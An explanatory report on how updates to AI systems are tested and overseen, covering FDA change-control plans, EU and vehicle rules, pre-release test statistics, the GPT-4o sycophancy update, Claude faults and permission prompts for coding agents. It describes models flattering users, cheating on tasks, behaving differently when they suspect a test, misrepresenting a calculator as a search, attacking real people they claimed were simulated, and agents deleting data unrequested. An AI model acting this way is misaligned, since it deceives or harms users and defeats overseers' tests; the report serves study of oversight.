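Blocking a bad update leaves the old version in use, and the old version may be failing as well. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges the two separately. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and retrained the model ten times. The first version detected 72.3% of cases. The seventh retraining lowered this to 70.2%. That was well above 65%, the level below which the system rejects a version outright, but the loss exceeded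 a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points, so the system referred the new version to clinicians. For the tenth retraining, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data, and detection fell to 42.8%. The system rejected the new version and also raised an alarm about the one already in use, which had failed on the same data.

A hospital in that position has no good version to install and may have to stop using the software. Afdideh and colleagues chose the limits for illustration and deliberately caused most of the failures, so the sepsis experiment mainly tests whether the system follows its own rules.

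### Fibresolve from version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In 2024, the FDA authorised Fibresolve and a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first major update.

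Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of this information is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

The plan set minimums for the share of patients with the disease that the software detects and the share without it that the software correctly clears. Version 2 also could not be more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

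| Measure | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease detected | Above 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | Above 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met every limit, so it needed no new application. It found only three more patients with the disease than version 1 and raised three fewer false alarms, differences that could easily be due to chance. The ten-point margin was also wide enough that version 2 would probably still have met that criterion if it had found three fewer patients than version 1.

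The developers had already used these 300 patients to test version 1 before its authorisation. Using them again allows a fair comparison between the versions but, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge, gives little new evidence about how the software would work in other hospitals. Employees of the manufacturer, Imvaria, co-wrote the study. Imvaria therefore developed the update, helped to test it and applied the limits, although FDA had agreed to them beforehand.

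### How many devices have plans

FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026, or about 1,195 devices without duplicates, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. If each device's maker applied to make a significant change every three months, FDA would receive nearly 4,800 applications a year.

Few makers of AI devices have used predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had plans. The researchers found that companies with differing levels of experience could get a plan authorised, and concluded that some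 unidentified barrier must be holding others back. Part of the reason may be that many makers don't expect to update their devices often enough to justify the work.

The public documents are often incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for only 72%.

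*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public documentation of 34 radiology devices with change control plans on a scale from 0 to 8. The scores covered the whole range, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far the incoming data could drift before the maker would retrain the model. For nine devices, the summary conflicted with FDA's database, and the researchers had to work out which was right.

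The FDA sees the complete plan, so a detail missing from a summary may still be in the plan. But a hospital with only the summary can't tell how much worse the next version could perform and still pass.

### Changes settled in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and many AI medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider decided on them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes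 changes the provider planned at that stage, so planned manual retraining should be exempt too.

Nobody can rely on the exception yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessments, so a company like Anthropic or OpenAI can't use Article 43(4) to avoid reassessing a model under the Code of Practice.

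The exception also provides less outside scrutiny than an FDA plan, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the listed uses. A company that sells recruitment software could therefore write its own list of permitted changes, approve the list and later decide that an update was on it.

Medical devices get an independent assessment, but their makers must also comply with the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation. Afdideh and colleagues argue that no EU law yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's plan, and that it is still unclear which changes count as substantial. The Digital Omnibus may eventually reduce the overlap between the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product's own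 law already gives equivalent protection.

### Certifying a carmaker's process or filing each update

Carmakers update the software in vehicles that people already own, often over the internet. Under UN Regulation 156, which the EU and some other countries apply, an approval authority certifies how a manufacturer handles these updates. The authority checks that the manufacturer can identify the software in each vehicle, work out which vehicles an update suits, protect the update from tampering, inform owners and keep records. The certificate lasts up to three years.

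The manufacturer then sorts its own updates. If an update doesn't affect anything the authority approved when it first allowed the model on the road, the manufacturer can release it and keep a record. If an update changes the braking system in a way that affects its approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. The authority therefore doesn't have to review updates such as a new music player, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise which updates affect an approval.

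Regulation 156 also requires a vehicle to be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This wouldn't help with an update that installs correctly but makes the car brake too late. A good process makes such mistakes less likely, but the authority that certified the process has not tested the update.

China keeps closer track of individual updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice requiring manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them. An update that changes the vehicle's approved safety characteristics also needs approval. If an update fixes a safety defect, the manufacturer must treat it as a recall and can't present it as routine maintenance.

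Unlike certifying a process, filing gives officials a record of every update and a chance to intervene, but they still have to find the filings that deserve attention. If 100 manufacturers each filed one update a month, officials would receive 1,200 filings a year, and any they didn't read would be of little use except to investigators after an accident. Developers of AI agents or chatbots may change something every day, so officials would probably need software to sort their filings.

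### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

Some American AI companies have agreed to a voluntary, company-wide form of process review in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

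The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. Until the standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but has no common measure for judging whether those rules are good enough. If a company requires its safety team to approve any update that lowers a safety score by more than two points, an auditor could examine 50 such updates and confirm that the team approved them all. The auditor would need technical expertise and access to the models to find out whether two points is a sensible limit, or whether the test measures anything important.

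### What approval in advance gives up

Nobody can list every useful change beforehand. Under an FDA plan, a significant change that isn't on the list goes back to the regulator for review, which delays the maker. A permitted change with an unexpected effect is more dangerous. Retraining might improve a tumour detector overall while making it worse on scans from an old machine that few hospitals still use. FDA asks makers to test important subgroups, monitor the device after release and consider when they would restore an earlier version. These precautions help only if the test data include scans from the old machine or somebody notices the problem later.

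The software can also change without its maker doing anything. Khan and Saeed point out that many medical systems rely on a general-purpose model from another company, which may retrain it. A plan that covers only the device maker's own changes would not cover that retraining. The maker could insist on a fixed version of the model, or on enough notice to run its tests before switching.

A plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose model. Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question, and two percentages describe most of what doctors need to know about its accuracy. A chatbot performs thousands of tasks, and further training can affect any of them, so no short list of acceptance criteria would be enough. A plan could still work for a narrow component, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The developer could agree on maximum rates of misses and false alarms, then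 retrain the filter whenever new forms of misuse appear.

Permitted changes can also interact. With five of them, there are 26 ways to combine two or more, and a maker is unlikely to test them all in advance. Suppose a plan lets the skin-lesion software lose up to three percentage points of sensitivity. Adding a new phone lowers sensitivity by two points, and retraining to reduce false alarms lowers it by another two. Each change is within the limit by itself, but on the new phone the retrained software could be four points worse than the original, or more if both changes affect the same patients. FDA asks the maker to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes. That assessment is partly guesswork until the maker has built the combined version, so the comparison with the original device before each release is more reliable.

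The greatest weakness is that the regulator relies on the developer's own tests. FDA agrees to the method beforehand, but doesn't have to see the results before an update reaches patients. Fixed acceptance criteria and separate test data make it harder for the developer to fool itself, and the records it has to keep let inspectors check its work afterwards. Reports from hospitals are a poor substitute for seeing the test results. In a study cited by Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues examined 943 reported problems involving AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate. The system collects reports of individual incidents, which don't include a gradual loss of accuracy.

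Some developers test updates with AI, using a language model as a "judge" to grade versions of a system and choose which to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard of accuracy for such judges, and proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects. Requiring this for every update would bring back much of the delay that a plan is meant to avoid. It is easier to justify for updates selected by a judge, because a version can score well due to the judge's mistakes without being any better for patients.

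## Automated tests before each update is released

For most changes to chatbots and programming agents, no regulator has agreed to acceptance criteria in advance. Developers rely on their own checks, which are mostly automatic and finish within hours or days. They can run the EU Code's light checks as part of the same routine.

### From the test suite to the last user

Frequent updates typically go through five steps. The developer runs the new version on a fixed test suite, a set of prompts or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. It compares the scores with those of the current version, since a score of 94% is a decline if the current version gets 97%. A few experts then use the new version briefly and look for anything odd. If they find nothing serious, the developer releases it to a small share of users (a canary group) and compares the results with everyone else's in an A/B test.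 Finally, the developer raises the share in stages, and software restores the old version if a measure such as the error rate crosses a set limit.

Running the suite, comparing scores and rolling back all scale well, because doubling the number of updates mainly doubles the computing bill. People still have to write the tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often creates a test after identifying a failure in a model, so its suite is best at showing when a known problem has returned.

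Expert trials become impractical when updates are frequent. If five experts each spend four hours on an update, a weekly release takes 20 hours of their time a week. Ten prompt changes a day would take 200 hours a day, which is full-time work for 25 people. A developer that changes its product this often has to skip the trial for most changes, so it needs a rule for choosing which changes get one.

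Automatic rollback works only for problems that software can measure quickly, such as crashes, and it can't repair damage that the new version has already done.

### How many prompts a test needs

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two equally good versions will rarely get exactly the same score. The developer has to decide how large a difference to treat as real. Testing at the 5% level means that a harmless update sets off an alarm 5% of the time. A test with 80% power detects a real change of a given size four times out of five. The number of prompts each version has to answer is then roughly

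*n* = (*a* × √(2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)) + *b* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)))² / (*q* − *p*)²

Here *p* is the old failure rate, *q* is the new one and *m* is their average. For a 5% significance level *a* is 1.96, and for 80% power *b* is 0.84. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the numerator is about 0.232 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each version needs about 2,300 prompts. The table lists the number of prompts needed to detect a doubling from other failure rates.

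| Rise in failure rate | Prompts per version at the 5% level | Prompts per version at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 950 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 51,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 512,000 |

Developers track many measures at once, which multiplies the false alarms. With 50 independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that a harmless update sets off none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so it raises at least one alarm 92% of the time. Some of those alarms are apparent improvements, but even if the developer ignores them, the figure is still 72%. Staff who have to investigate an alarm after nearly every update will soon stop taking alarms seriously. (Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can say by how much without studying the particular suite.)

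Tightening each test to the 0.1% level reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 5,000 prompts per version. A developer that kept using 2,300 would detect the rise only 31% of the time. Another method needs fewer prompts: stay at the 5% level and rerun only the measures that raise an alarm, using fresh prompts. A harmless update then fails both rounds on at least one measure about 12% of the time, but a real rise from 1% to 2% is detected in both rounds only 64% of the time.

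Giving both versions the same prompts can save a lot of work, because only the prompts where their results differ matter. If the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on and on an equal number of others, about 800 shared prompts are enough to detect the increase.

Live traffic can provide the large samples that a test suite can't. Suppose a service handles 10 million messages a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. The new version receives 2,300 messages in about half an hour and 235,000 in two and a half days. In both cases, about 47 messages go wrong, roughly 23 more than with the old version, before the developer can reliably detect that the failure rate has doubled. That many failures may be acceptable if each is a badly formatted table, but not if each is an agent wiping a customer's disk.

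The software that monitors a staged release usually checks the figures repeatedly as they come in, which is another source of false alarms. Checking a single measure ten times at the 5% significance level raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%, so the developer has to set a stricter threshold for each check.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

All of this depends on the developer measuring the right thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

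The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

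The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

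OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. A larger A/B test would probably not have changed that decision, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked a version whose fault was being too agreeable. Thumbs-up data had also helped to train the model, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of signal that had distorted the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

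Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

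OpenAI then committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before every launch, and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an early trial for volunteers. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be slight.

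Taking testers' impressions more seriously will lead to some false alarms, because testers sometimes feel uneasy about a harmless update. A developer can often find out whether an impression is right by turning it into a test. If testers suspect that a model has become too agreeable, the developer can write prompts in which users propose bad ideas, then count how often each version agrees with them. About 150 prompts per version would be enough to detect a rise from 25% to 40%. Writing them might take a day, which is a short delay for a product with 500 million users.

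### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which Claude's answers got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Each describes three separate faults.

| Fault | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
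| Stray foreign characters and errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Software sometimes lost the most likely next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 10 to 18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new instruction made Claude Code too brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

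These faults affected quality rather than safety, but a safety fault could get past the same checks. Users' complaints prompted both investigations. In both periods, the complaints were at first hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, partly because each fault affected different users at different times.

The misrouted requests show how an average can hide a fault. At first, only 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, went to the wrong servers. If Claude normally failed on 10% of requests and the wrong servers doubled that to 20%, the overall failure rate would have risen to only 10.08%. Detecting that increase would take more than two million requests per version. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take about 200 requests from each, but someone would first have to think of doing so.

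On 29 August 2025, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the routing fault much worse. At the peak two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Testing the model again before release would not have helped, because the fault was in how the live system directed requests. Anthropic therefore decided to also run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

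One of the 2026 changes went wrong even though the tests had been roughly right. Anthropic had found that making Claude Code reason less by default would make it slightly less intelligent but greatly reduce waiting, and it chose speed. Users told the company they would rather have the intelligence. No test of the model could have shown which users would prefer.

The lost reasoning came from a programming mistake. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude kept working but forgot why it had chosen to do what it was doing. The mistake got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic staff using the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later gave its automated code reviewer the faulty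 code along with the surrounding code. The reviewer found the mistake when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

A test suite can include the right kind of task and still have too few tasks to reliably detect a drop in performance. An instruction in Claude's system prompt told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. When staff investigated, they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that meant solving 67% of tasks instead of 70%, a single run of 500 tasks on each version would detect the drop only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,800 tasks per version.

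Outsiders can sometimes do this kind of comparison. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become less likely to research a problem before editing code, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a new version must run for a while before it is released more widely. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. More tests will find more real faults, but each added measurement also brings more false alarms, so Anthropic will need larger samples or stricter thresholds for raising an alarm.

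### A Grok prompt that nobody reviewed

A release process can't catch problems in a change that bypasses it. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. The new prompt instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that the person who made it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts.

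xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that automated systems miss, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder (2025) makes the same connection between the two incidents. A written policy had therefore failed at least once already. A stronger control is software that refuses to install any prompt without a record of a completed test and a second person's approval.

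Mandatory testing before release still needs an emergency route. OpenAI limited the harm from its GPT-4o update by changing a system prompt late on a Sunday night. It could not have done so if every change had to spend a week in testing. The emergency route could require approval from two people, at any hour, and the full tests could run the next day.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a thorough test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude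 Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. But suppose, in the worst case, that it always behaves well when it suspects a test and does something harmful in 2% of the runs where it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate of harm is 0.08%. Among 2,300 prompts, the developer would see about two failures instead of 46 and would probably release the model.

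Experiments suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short study that its author calls tentative, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

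Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose respected the warnings 61% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions respected the warnings only 23% of the time, presumably because they took them for a trick.

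In another experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. This may explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line mentioned agent behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

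Comparing an update's test results with the current version's is reliable only if both models suspect they are being tested about equally often. Suppose a model causes harm in 2% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and in none of the runs in which it does. If an update only raises the share of test runs in which the model is suspicious from 50% to 90%, the measured rate of harm falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the update wrongly appears five times safer.

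Recent models seem to be getting more suspicious that they are being tested. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this suspicion than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits and found that suspicion of a test had affected a real choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't correct the scores. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

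A failed test still deserves attention when the model suspected that its surroundings were simulated. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. The OpenAI results suggest that some failures of this kind will be false alarms, but investigating a false alarm does far less harm than releasing a model that attacks real people.

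### Replaying real conversations

Building tests from real conversations makes them harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own. Software then counts how often the new answers contain each kind of bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests.

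The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour after release. They recorded their predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking beforehand. Across all the models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by about a factor of ten, so a predicted doubling is weak evidence by itself. The method still predicted large changes better than OpenAI's usual difficult prompts did. It would also have revealed a new problem in GPT-5.1, which used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search.

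Replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need people or software to search deliberately for rare and severe failures. It also produces only one new answer per conversation, so it could miss a problem that builds up over weeks, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, but they could use public ones. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat dataset, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Results with that level of error could still help a regulator decide which updates to examine.

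Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents act on files and websites that keep changing, and repeating their commands on live systems could do damage. OpenAI has a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, software could usually tell the real session from the imitation. After OpenAI gave the imitating model the original files and records of past tool calls, the software did little better than guessing. But OpenAI warns that small inconsistencies in the imitation can still reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and newer models are better at noticing them.

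Real use by a small group can reveal failures that no test has found. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when some of the company's staff used a model built for very long tasks, they observed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions before giving a limited group access again.

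## Human approval of each agent action

Developers can't test every command that an agent might run on a customer's computer. Many coding agents can therefore ask the user for permission before acting, which was the default in Claude Code until August 2026. Nothing runs until the user answers, so a careful user could prevent even irreversible damage. But a busy agent may ask hundreds of times in a session, and people don't read every request with the same care.

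### What the user sees

In Claude Code's manual mode, the type of tool determines whether the agent has to ask for approval. Anthropic's documentation shows an example request for a command that runs a project's tests. The user sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a notice that it requires approval. The user can answer yes, yes without being asked again about this kind of command, yes with a switch to auto mode, or no. The second and third answers also reduce the number of later requests.

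A request like this shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't included enough information for them to decide (a few reports involved both). The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

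### Approval rates and ways around the prompt

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and argued that many users were approving by reflex.

Approval rates alone can't prove that reviewers are careless. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests, and so does someone who refuses 3% at random. The rise from 93% doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful either. Newer models may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal, and the two figures may cover different groups of users.

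Users' settings are better evidence that people are tired of answering prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a language interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule meant for one harmless script also lets the agent write and run one that deletes files. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Some of these people may work inside a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much less risky.

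Developers' own accounts are similar. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

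Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards doesn't make up for a careless approval, because an action can do harm without leaving any trace in the finished code, for example by sending a password to an outside server.

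Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful about approvals either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for agent use, which could affect both how many incidents developers hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. The respondents weren't a representative sample, but these results give little reason to expect that more warnings would help.

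### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people notice bad requests, researchers need to know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer.

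The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The people would have added very little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

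Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers did poorly, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

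Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was preparing to make auto mode the default. The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in a controlled environment, and 30.8% of those surveyed said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for people working on their own systems. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more alert than usual, and the planted commands were more blatant than many real mistakes. The published results cover only dangerous commands and give no rate of false alarms, so nobody can tell how much harmless work the testers or auto mode would have stopped.

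Anthropic took sessions from real projects, all from May and June 2026 and already flagged by its safety systems, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the approval method.

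None of this shows that auto mode is better than a person who reads every request. Anthropic conceded in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who already do so. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What independent studies found

People did much better in an independently funded experiment with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

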